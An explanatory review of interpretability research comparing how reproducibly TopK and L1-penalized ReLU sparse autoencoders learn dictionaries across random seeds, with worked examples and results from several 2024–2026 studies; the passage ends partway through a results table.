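# TopK versus ReLU sparse autoencoders: which reproduces better across random seeds

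## How sparse autoencoders work and how agreement between seeds is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model, to split them into parts that a person can interpret. Training starts from random numbers, and two SAEs that differ only in those numbers often learn different parts. Most of the debate is about which of two designs learns more similar parts from one random start to the next. The ReLU SAE uses a penalty to limit the number of parts in use, while the TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of parts for every input.

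Published studies disagree on whether TopK or ReLU SAEs reproduce better across random seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that TopK SAEs reproduced far better. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that ReLU SAEs reproduced better.

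### What an SAE computes

At every layer, a language model turns each token of its input into a vector of numbers called an activation. A single coordinate of that vector, or neuron, seldom stands for one thing and may respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation, superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, as overlapping directions in the activation space. If this is right and only a few concepts are active at any one token, a good enough search should find a large set of directions such that every activation is a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for these directions.

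It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that produces the zeros. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which is used to compute its activation, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that activation. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Song and colleagues used a width of 16,384 for Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose activations have 768 entries. The word "feature" is best kept for a supposed true unit of the model, which a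 latent may or may not capture.

With more latents than coordinates there are infinitely many ways to write $x$ exactly, so reconstruction alone settles nothing. Training therefore minimizes a loss that trades reconstruction against sparsity,

$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(z),$$

where $S$ is a measure of how much of $z$ is in use and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Two numbers then describe the finished SAE. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, and explained variance (EV) is the share of the variance of the activations that the reconstruction captures.

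### The ReLU SAE and the TopK SAE

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compares the TopK and ReLU designs. Apart from a few details of bias and scaling, they differ in the function $\sigma$ and in the loss.

| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Function $\sigma$ | sets negative values to zero | keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero |
| Loss | $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$ | $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$ |
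| Control over L0 | indirect, by tuning $\lambda$ | direct, by choosing $k$ |
| Active latents on one input | varies | $k$ |

The L1 norm $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latent activations. It is a differentiable substitute for the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient, and TopK does not need it. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the $k$ highest hidden activations in a network for classifying images of digits and toys. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later applied the idea to activations of GPT-2 and GPT-4. Their method also includes an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents (those that never, or almost never, activate) on the error left by the active ones.

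A small example shows the effect of this difference. The activation has three entries, $x=(2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.3)$, and the dictionary has four latents. The first three latents point along the three axes, and the fourth points opposite to the second. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so before any nonlinearity the latents have the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.9.

Suppose the ReLU SAE has $\lambda=0.8$. If a latent overlaps with no other active latent, its activation $z$ contributes $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$ to the loss, where $s$ is its raw value. This is smallest at $z=s-\lambda/2$, so an encoder bias of −0.4, which subtracts 0.4 from every raw value, reduces the loss. The latent activations are then (1.6, 0.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.6, 0.5, 0). The squared error is 0.41 and the penalty is 0.8 × 2.1 = 1.68, for a loss of 2.09. Leaving the two active latents at their full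 values of 2.0 and 0.9 would cut the error to 0.09 but raise the penalty to 2.32, for a higher loss of 2.41.

The TopK SAE with $k=2$ keeps 2.0 and 0.9 unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its reconstruction is (2.0, 0.9, 0) and its loss is 0.09. Both SAEs select the same two latents, but the ReLU SAE underestimates their activations, a systematic error called shrinkage.

The two SAEs also differ on the input (1.2, 1.1, 1.0). In the ReLU SAE, all three axis latents exceed the bias and activate at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The TopK SAE keeps only two and drops the third, though it is nearly as strong as the others. When an input has one strong component and the rest is noise, the TopK SAE still activates two latents, so the second one represents noise.

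*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a loophole in the ReLU SAE's loss. Dividing a latent's encoder weights by ten and multiplying its decoder direction by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts that latent's penalty to a tenth. Developers prevent this either by rescaling each decoder direction to length one after every training step or by weighting each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. A decoder direction's length is therefore a matter of convention, so comparisons between dictionaries use only the angle between directions.

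### BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs

A BatchTopK SAE limits the average number of active latents per input to $k$ across a batch, so one input may use more latents than another. If the batch is the two inputs above and $k=2$, it keeps the four largest values overall, which are 2.0 from the first input and 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 from the second.

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold. Below the threshold the latent outputs zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged. A threshold of 0.4 would turn the first input into (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0), which has the same two latents active as the ReLU SAE but without the shrinkage.

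A gated SAE uses one step to compute whether a latent is active and another to compute how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first step. Paulo and Belrose group gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs because both are trained with an L1 loss.

### What a seed changes

Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss. The loss has many local minima, so the final weights depend on the initial weights and on the data seen during training. The seed is the number that fixes the random draws, which always determine the initial weights and, in some studies, the order of the training data.

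Paulo and Belrose varied only the initial weights; all their SAEs saw the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues did the same, using one shared seed to sample the activations. So did Song and colleagues, whose published code sets the global random state once, before the loop over runs, so that every run draws the same sequence of batches. In *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), however, the seed controls both the weights and the data order.

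A study that varies both should find less agreement, other things being equal. But this difference cannot explain the conflicting results, because the three studies that disagree most clearly all vary the same thing.

### Agreement that comes from the starting point

Two runs that start from the same weights may end up similar simply because neither moved far. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between SAEs on adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, and reported good correspondence. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in the collection was initialized with the same seed, and judged that the good correspondence likely depends on this.

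Two independent random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular. But when two SAEs of the same width share a seed, latent 7,000 starts out as the same direction in both, with a cosine similarity of 1. Any of this initial similarity that survives training counts as agreement. It is unknown how much survived in Gemma Scope, because Paulo and Belrose reasoned from the shared seed and did not retrain the SAEs.

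The dispute over archetypal SAEs provides measurements that Gemma Scope lacks. Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 to fix seed dependence. The method runs k-means clustering on the activations and forces every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres (a relaxed version allows a small, bounded departure). Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, a companion to their paper on aligned training, point out that the k-means step gives every run the same centres and that each latent starts exactly on one of them. Two runs with different seeds therefore begin training with identical dictionaries. The seed still changes the encoder weights and the data order, but the score compares only the decoders.

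To test what the averaging constraint contributes, they trained TopK SAEs of 4,096 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between the dictionaries of two runs (one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest latent) over 50 million tokens. For archetypal SAEs with the shared start, the distance stayed at zero throughout. With random starts, it began at about 0.88 and fell to about 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts it reached about 0.17. So when the runs started from different random points, their dictionaries converged more slowly with the constraint than without it.

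A second experiment instead gave the shared start to an ordinary TopK SAE. On image activations from the vision model DINOv2, the distance between runs after one-to-one matching dropped from 0.433 to 0.068, compared with 0.243 for the archetypal SAE. On Pythia-160M it dropped from 0.200 to 0.112, compared with 0.170. A shared start can make nearly any SAE look reproducible. The paper therefore distinguishes *stability*, agreement at the end of training, from *stabilization*, the convergence of runs that began apart. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

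Brzozowski and Chung also raise a problem with cosine similarity. Activations often sit far from the origin, and cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so directions near the average activation all look alike. Subtracting the average activation reduced the mean pairwise cosine similarity among k-means centres on Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized their activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library.

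The case about the shared start is strong because it follows from the design, but the evidence on whether the constraint ever helps is weaker. The image data came from a single class (rabbits), the language data came from one layer of one small model, and the experiments included no hyperparameter sweep. Choi and colleagues tried to include archetypal SAEs in their comparison but left them out because they could not get stable results.

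### How to score two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, because reordering them the same way in the encoder and decoder doesn't change the function the SAE computes. Comparing two SAEs therefore requires first deciding which latent of one corresponds to which latent of the other, and there are two common ways to do this.

One-to-one matching pairs every latent of seed A with a different latent of seed B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. In an early blog post on the Paulo and Belrose work, EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, reported that a comparison at 131,000 latents took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory. Nearest-neighbor matching takes much less computation. It matches each latent of seed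 A to its most similar latent in seed B, and several latents can share the same neighbor.

Suppose each SAE has three latents. The table holds the cosine similarities of their decoder directions.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Both methods match A1 with B1, at a similarity of 0.95. A2 and A3 are both most similar to B2, at 0.75 and 0.72. Nearest-neighbor matching pairs both with B2, so the average similarity is (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.807, and all three pairs are above 0.7. One-to-one matching can pair B2 with only one of them. Pairing A2 with B2 leaves A3 with B3, at 0.20. Pairing A3 with B2 and A2 with B3, at 0.65, gives a higher total. The average is then (0.95 + 0.65 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.773, and two of the three pairs are above 0.7.

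Nearest-neighbor scores also depend on which SAE the matching starts from. In the table's columns, the best similarities for B1, B2 and B3 are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.65. Their average is 0.783, and two of them are above 0.7. For this reason, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the scores from the two directions.

In practice the two matching methods usually give similar results. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbors. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched under the two methods overlapped by about 98% in their SAEs. Nearest-neighbor matching is riskier for dictionaries with many near-copies of the same direction, because it can match a whole cluster of latents in one SAE to a single latent in the other.

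Three scores build on these matchings, and the three studies at the centre of the dispute each use a different one.

**PW-MCC**, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, is the choice of Song and colleagues. It is the average absolute cosine similarity of decoder directions after the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\bigl|\cos(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

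Here $F$ is the width, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are decoder directions, and $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. In the example, PW-MCC is 0.773. A value of 1 means the dictionaries are identical up to order, length and sign, but even random dictionaries score above zero because the search for the best pairing finds some similarity between them. Because of the absolute value, PW-MCC would count the second and fourth latents of the earlier worked example as a perfect match, even though they point in opposite directions. Latent activations are never negative, so a direction and its opposite detect different things.

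**Shared fraction** is the share of latents whose match has a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use a strict version, in which they run the one-to-one matching once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a similarity above 0.7. In the example, the decoder matching pairs A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. If the encoder matching instead paired A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, neither latent would count, however high the similarities, and the shared fraction would fall from two thirds to one third. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports both a loose and a strict version, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separately reports how often the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner, with no similarity threshold. Percentages of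 common latents from different papers can therefore measure different things.

The 0.7 cutoff comes from EleutherAI's comparison of two TopK SAEs of about 32,000 latents, in which the distribution of matched similarities had two peaks, one high and one low. A cutoff at 0.7 excluded more than 99% of the latents on which encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. This makes 0.7 a reasonable choice for those SAEs, but the low point between the peaks may be elsewhere for a ReLU SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues varied their own cutoff to check for this kind of problem, and the ranking of the SAE types they compared stayed the same.

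**Reappearance rate**, the measure of Gerasimov and colleagues, describes one latent at a time. They train many SAEs, choose one as the anchor, and ask for each of its latents in how many of the other $N$ SAEs some latent has a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

$$\hat{p}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_j\cos\bigl(a_i,\,b^{(k)}_j\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr]$$

This is nearest-neighbor matching, so in the example A1, A2 and A3 would all count as present in seed B. The rate needs many runs to be informative. With three seeds there are only two comparisons, so a latent can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. Their main experiment has 96 SAEs, giving 95 comparisons per latent. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (4 or fewer).

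A score that averages similarities, such as PW-MCC, and one that counts pairs above a cutoff, such as the shared fraction, can rank the same SAEs in opposite order. If every matched pair in one design has a similarity of 0.69, just under the cutoff, its PW-MCC is 0.69 and its shared fraction is zero. If half the pairs in a second design are at 0.95 and half at 0.25, its PW-MCC is only 0.60 but its shared fraction is one half. So large a reversal is unlikely in practice, because EleutherAI found that similarities form two peaks, with few latents just under the cutoff. Milder reversals remain possible, and scores can also differ depending on whether dead latents are included in the average.

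Choi and colleagues use "MCC" for mean coefficient correlation, which is a different quantity from the MCC of Song and colleagues. They match latents by decoder direction, then correlate the activations of each matched pair across many inputs. They call the similarity of the directions decoder cosine similarity (DCS), which is comparable to PW-MCC. DCS and MCC can differ widely. On activations from the vision model CLIP, with dictionaries 16 times as wide as the activation, they measured a DCS of 0.694 and an MCC of 0.276 for the matching-pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time to fit the remaining error. Its directions were fairly similar across seeds, but the matched latents mostly differed in which inputs activated them or how strongly.

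## The case that TopK reproduces better

Paulo and Belrose reported that only 30% of the latents in a large SAE reappeared under another seed. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of splitting up activations rather than a list of the units a model really uses. Song and colleagues accept that instability is common, but argue that the right design and enough training give stable dictionaries without any added mechanism to make separate runs agree. Their main evidence is the comparison of TopK with ReLU.

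### Why they expect agreement

Song and colleagues argue that reproducible dictionaries save labor. Researchers label latents by hand or with a language model, and if the latents change with every seed, they must label each new SAE from scratch. Song and colleagues also argue that reproducibility helps when developers train an SAE on private data and publish only the dictionary and the labels. Outsiders then cannot check a label against the text behind it, but they can put more faith in a latent that appeared in several independent runs. Methods that steer a model with a latent, or use one to remove knowledge, already assume that the latent is well defined.

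Song and colleagues argue that sparsity narrows the choice of dictionary, although some researchers had ruled out a unique one because a wide dictionary can represent the same activation in many ways. They adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must match if both reconstruct suitable data exactly with $k$ latents per input, and they argue that TopK training pushes an SAE toward those conditions. In a small synthetic test, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. SAEs on real activations always leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, and the case for TopK depends mostly on experiments on language models.

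### Seven types of SAE on two language models

Song and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations are three times as long, and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. On Pythia, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents with three seeds per configuration, which gives three pairs to compare. On Gemma, they trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with two seeds, which gives one pair. Matching dictionaries of that size takes a lot of compute, and for Gemma they report only the final scores.

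Song and colleagues compared ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU, P-Anneal and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs. P-Anneal is a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty changes during training. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains a series of nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside them. They trained each type at six sparsity settings. For types that set L0 directly, the targets were 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. For ReLU SAEs, the penalty weight ranged from 0.012 to 0.06. They then kept the setting with the highest final PW-MCC for each type.

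| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Chosen setting | Gemma-2-2B | Chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | $k=20$ | 0.790 | $k=80$ |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | $k=20$ | 0.740 | $k=80$ |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | $k=20$ | 0.584 | $k=80$ |
| ReLU | 0.474 | penalty 0.06 | 0.572 | penalty 0.03 |

TopK scored 0.344 higher than ReLU on Pythia and 0.218 higher on Gemma, which are large gaps for a score that cannot exceed 1. Gated, JumpReLU and P-Anneal SAEs all scored between the two on both models. The four types in the table ranked in the same order on both models.

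In the middle rows, applying the limit over a batch instead of to each input lowered agreement by about 0.05 on each model. Adding the nested dictionaries lowered it by another 0.14 on Pythia and 0.16 on Gemma, where Matryoshka BatchTopK ended up only 0.012 above ReLU. This variant has the same direct control over L0 as BatchTopK, so that control is not enough to produce high agreement, and another part of the training objective can undo most of TopK's advantage.

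Agreement rose steadily over training. On Pythia, BatchTopK started below the gated SAEs but later passed them, and its curve had not levelled off when training stopped at about 244,000 steps. Song and colleagues suggest that longer training might increase agreement further.

Liu describes a similar lag in more detail in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction loss of TopK SAEs levelled off by epoch 20. The similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to a nearest-neighbor average of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Liu checked the pattern on three Pythia models, including Pythia-160M. An SAE's loss can therefore level off while its dictionary still depends heavily on the seed.

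This matters most for the Gemma scores. The Gemma dictionaries had four times as many latents as the Pythia ones but trained on the same 500 million tokens, about 7,600 per latent against 30,500, so they probably stopped further from their final state. Liu's curves are for TopK and give no reason to think that ReLU would catch up with more training. But the published gaps were measured at one stopping point, and the BatchTopK and gated curves show that the ranking of two types can reverse earlier in training.

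### Whether matched latents mean the same thing

A high cosine similarity would matter little if the two latents in a pair responded to different text, so Song and colleagues checked this by matching the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia. They recorded activations on 100,000 text examples, and GPT-4.1 wrote a short explanation of each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-4.1 then rated the similarity of the two explanations in a pair from 1 to 10. The table gives the average rating of 20 pairs in each of five ranges of cosine similarity.

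| Cosine similarity of the pair | Pairs in the range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

About 83% of the pairs fall in the top range of cosine similarity. In one of these pairs, both latents activate on the word "births" in the category tags of Wikipedia pages. In a pair from a low range, one latent activates on the token "int" and the other on "Image", and GPT-4.1 rated the pair 2. But two latents with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 both activate on the word "yellow" and got a rating of 9, so a cutoff at 0.7 can miss latents that have the same function.

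The check supports PW-MCC as a measure more than it supports ranking TopK above ReLU. It used only TopK SAEs and 100 of about 16,000 pairs, and the same model wrote and graded the explanations. The top similarity range is very wide, so it is unclear from the ratings whether a pair at 0.6 agrees as well as a pair at 0.95. The check does help interpret the low ReLU score, because when a matched pair has low similarity, its two latents usually stand for different things. The labels of a dictionary with many such pairs would not carry over to another run.

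### What the sweep leaves open

Song and colleagues chose each type's setting by its PW-MCC because reconstruction alone cannot identify the best $k$ for a TopK SAE. Reconstruction always improves as $k$ grows. They argue that agreement between seeds can identify the best $k$, because it falls when $k$ is too large or too small. Their comparison therefore shows how reproducible each type can be made within the range they searched.

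This comparison does not show which type reproduces better at equal sparsity and equal reconstruction quality, which is how SAE designs are usually compared. The chosen TopK SAE on Pythia has 20 active latents per input, while the chosen ReLU SAE has whatever L0 resulted from a penalty of 0.06. The selection does not hold EV equal either. An SAE that captures only the easy part of an activation may agree with one trained from another seed for that reason alone. Song and colleagues warn in their appendix that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may be a sign of a $k$ so small that the SAE learns a consistent but incomplete set of features. This is a concern when the selected $k$ is the smallest in the sweep.

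On Pythia the best settings also lie at the edge of the range tested. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK all did best at 20, the lowest target, and ReLU did best at 0.06, the strongest penalty. The Pythia gap of 0.344 could therefore be too small or too large, because a smaller $k$ might have raised the TopK score further and a stronger penalty might have raised the ReLU score. The possible TopK gain would fit earlier studies, cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which agreement between TopK SAEs falls as $k$ rises.

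The Gemma result is safer on this point because its best settings, $k=80$ and a penalty of 0.03, both lie inside the range. TopK still leads by 0.218, but that figure comes from a single pair of dictionaries per type, so it doesn't show how much the lead would vary with other seeds.

The sweep also varied only sparsity, so every SAE type trained with the same learning rate, $3\times10^{-4}$, which may suit some types better than others. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including latents that rarely or never activate, and the ReLU SAEs had more of these.

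*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two types on both of these models with L0 nearly matched, and ReLU reproduces better. It uses five seeds of each type, selects 1,500 latents by a fixed rule, and scores every pair of seeds in both directions. On Pythia-160M, 49.3% of the TopK dictionary (L0 of 64.0) reappeared in another seed, compared with 77.0% of the ReLU dictionary (L0 of 58.8). On Gemma-2-2B, the shares were 58.3% for TopK (L0 of 63.9) and 73.8% for ReLU (L0 of 59.6).

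An L0 of 64 may be too high for TopK, since it is more than three times the best $k$ on Pythia. That objection is much weaker for Gemma, where the best $k$ in Song and colleagues' sweep was 80. The two studies also use different scores, and a direct test would compute PW-MCC at matched L0. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that TopK would keep its lead at matched L0.

### Replies and replications

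Song and colleagues respond to Paulo and Belrose on whether SAEs trained with different seeds can agree, but they don't address whether TopK or ReLU reproduces better. The 2025 version of their paper describes the 30% overlap as a result "for Standard SAEs", their name for ReLU SAEs, even though Paulo and Belrose had found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. A 2026 version drops those words. The 30% doesn't directly conflict with the 0.80 that Song and colleagues emphasize. The 30% is the share of latents that count as the same in two dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, while the 0.80 is an average similarity in a dictionary an eighth as wide, on a much smaller model.

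Brzozowski and Chung note the conflict over the ranking but do not take a side. They describe Song and colleagues' result as holding "in their selected settings". They also report that Paulo and Belrose, in the public discussion of their paper, suggested that different rates of dead latents might explain part of the disagreement.

Other groups' results support TopK's similarity score more clearly than its lead over ReLU. Brzozowski and Chung measured a distance of 0.200 between ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.80. Song and colleagues got 0.818 on layer 8 of the same model, with a dictionary four times as wide and different training text. A TopK score near 0.8 on this model is therefore probably not specific to one codebase. But Brzozowski and Chung trained no ReLU SAEs, so their result can't show which type reproduces better.

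TopK beats ReLU in some independent tests, though less decisively or on a different question. On CLIP activations, with SAEs 16 times as wide as the activation and an L0 of about 128, Choi and colleagues measured a decoder similarity of 0.558 for TopK and 0.525 for ReLU, a tenth of the gap on Pythia.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a clear win for TopK on a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 coordinates and represents 22 of them well. With 128 latents, three seeds and an L0 of about 4 for both types, TopK SAEs recovered all 22 in every run, while SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered 77% on average. The experiment tested recovery, not agreement between seeds, but the three TopK runs must agree on those 22 directions because they all found them, whatever the other latents do. But the advantage depended on choosing the right $k$. The TopK score fell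 to 0.53 at $k=6$ and 0.11 at $k=13$.

In a larger synthetic test by Choi and colleagues, with activations of 768 entries and about 60 active directions per input, the order reversed as the dictionary grew, and ReLU SAEs did better. With 3,072 true directions, both types recovered them almost perfectly, at a similarity of about 0.98. With 6,144, ReLU SAEs scored 0.970 and TopK SAEs 0.810. With 9,216, ReLU SAEs scored 0.777 and TopK SAEs 0.227. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which synthetic setting best resembles the activations of a real model.

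## The case that L1-penalized ReLU reproduces better

Before anyone compared ReLU and TopK SAEs directly, two studies of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, found that ReLU SAEs from different runs agreed closely. Direct comparisons began when Paulo and Belrose measured much lower agreement between TopK SAEs and looked for the reason.

### Early results on GPT-2

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2's residual stream. Each SAE had 46,080 latents and was trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they recorded the highest cosine similarity to any latent in an SAE from a second seed, and concluded that the two SAEs had learned similar features. The seed set both the text sample and the initial weights, so this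 was a harder test than varying the weights alone.

The same study shows that an L1 penalty alone does not make a dictionary reproducible. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs end to end, replacing the activation inside the model with the SAE's output and penalizing changes to the model's predictions. These SAEs had the same ReLU and the same kind of sparsity penalty, but their latents differed widely between seeds. Agreement returned when the loss also penalized changes to the model's activations at later layers. Many different dictionaries can probably preserve the predictions equally well.

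Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents, an L0 between 35 and 44, and 300 million tokens each. They were testing whether wide SAEs learn things that narrow ones miss, and used SAEs of equal width as a baseline. In that baseline, 94% of latents had a decoder similarity above 0.7 to some latent in the other SAE.

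They chose that cutoff by adding latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, one at a time. Latents with similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they contributed something new. Latents above 0.7 tended to increase it because the narrower SAE already represented the same thing. This gives the 0.7 cutoff a basis in ReLU SAEs, separate from the two peaks that EleutherAI saw in TopK SAEs. The right cutoff varies between SAEs, though, and Leask and colleagues settled on 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

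Paulo and Belrose cite both studies for the claim that more than 90% of latents agree between GPT-2 seeds, but only Leask and colleagues give such a percentage. Braun and colleagues show a distribution of similarities. Paulo and Belrose suggest that their own figures are much lower because the earlier SAEs had fewer latents and used ReLU. Width is a weak explanation, because Braun and colleagues' dictionaries had more latents than the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, although only about 26,000 latents in one of those dictionaries activated on a sample of 500,000 tokens. Looser matching is not a good explanation either, because Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same share of shared latents with both matching methods. The activation function is therefore the more likely cause.

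### Paulo and Belrose's experiments

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile. They found that 42% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in an SAE from another seed, by their strict definition of a shared latent. An earlier post by EleutherAI reported 53% for the same model, block, width and number of tokens. Paulo and Belrose do not explain the change, so the figure may be uncertain by as much as ten points.

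A latent that is missing from one other SAE may turn up in a third. To test this, they trained seven more SAEs and matched all 36 pairs. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero. If the fit is right, some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds one trained. But nine seeds are too few to distinguish these latents from uncommon ones, since a latent that appears in 10% of all runs has a 43% chance of being absent from eight others.

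Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent, then used the explanation to guess which passages activate it. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, where chance is 0.5. Its best match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. A single TopK SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced.

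The latents that activated most often also tended to reappear in all eight other SAEs, while the rarest tended to reappear in none. But many unmatched latents activated more often than latents matched in all eight.

On Pythia-160M, a wider dictionary or a larger $k$ lowered the overlap between seeds, and longer training raised it. Paulo and Belrose show these effects as curves without printed values. The EleutherAI post reports that at 131,000 latents, the encoder and decoder matchings chose different partners for more than 30% of latents, even with no similarity threshold. Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

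The effect of $k$ fits the sweep by Song and colleagues, whose TopK SAEs on Pythia agreed best at the smallest $k$. The effect of training length makes the conflict between the two studies harder to explain. Paulo and Belrose trained on about 244,000 tokens per latent, eight times as many as Song and colleagues used on the same model, so insufficient training is unlikely to have caused the low overlap.

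The 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B comes from TopK SAEs, though Song and colleagues attributed it to "Standard SAEs" in 2025. Paulo and Belrose call the Llama SAEs TopK, and their formula uses the TopK function. This overlap shows that TopK SAEs with wide dictionaries can reproduce poorly on a larger model. It is not evidence about ReLU, because Paulo and Belrose compared activation functions only on GPT-2.

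An early EleutherAI post covered only TopK SAEs but suggested that ReLU SAEs might agree more across seeds, because they optimize less aggressively for sparsity. Paulo and Belrose then trained several types of SAE on GPT-2 and found more overlap across seeds for ReLU and gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even after controlling for sparsity. They suggest that TopK's discontinuity, the sudden jump when one latent displaces another among the top $k$, may make its loss harder to optimize consistently.

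The paper shows this comparison only in a plot, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The comparison controls for L0 but not EV. At equal L0, a ReLU SAE usually reconstructs less of the activation, partly because of shrinkage, and poorer reconstruction could raise agreement, as it could for TopK at a very small $k$. Settling this requires reconstruction scores alongside the agreement scores.

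### ReLU and TopK at equal sparsity and at equal reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using 1 billion tokens of web text and an auxiliary loss for dead latents. Stable latents are those with a reappearance rate of at least 95%, and unstable latents are those with a rate of at most 5%.

| SAE type | L0 | EV | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
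|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
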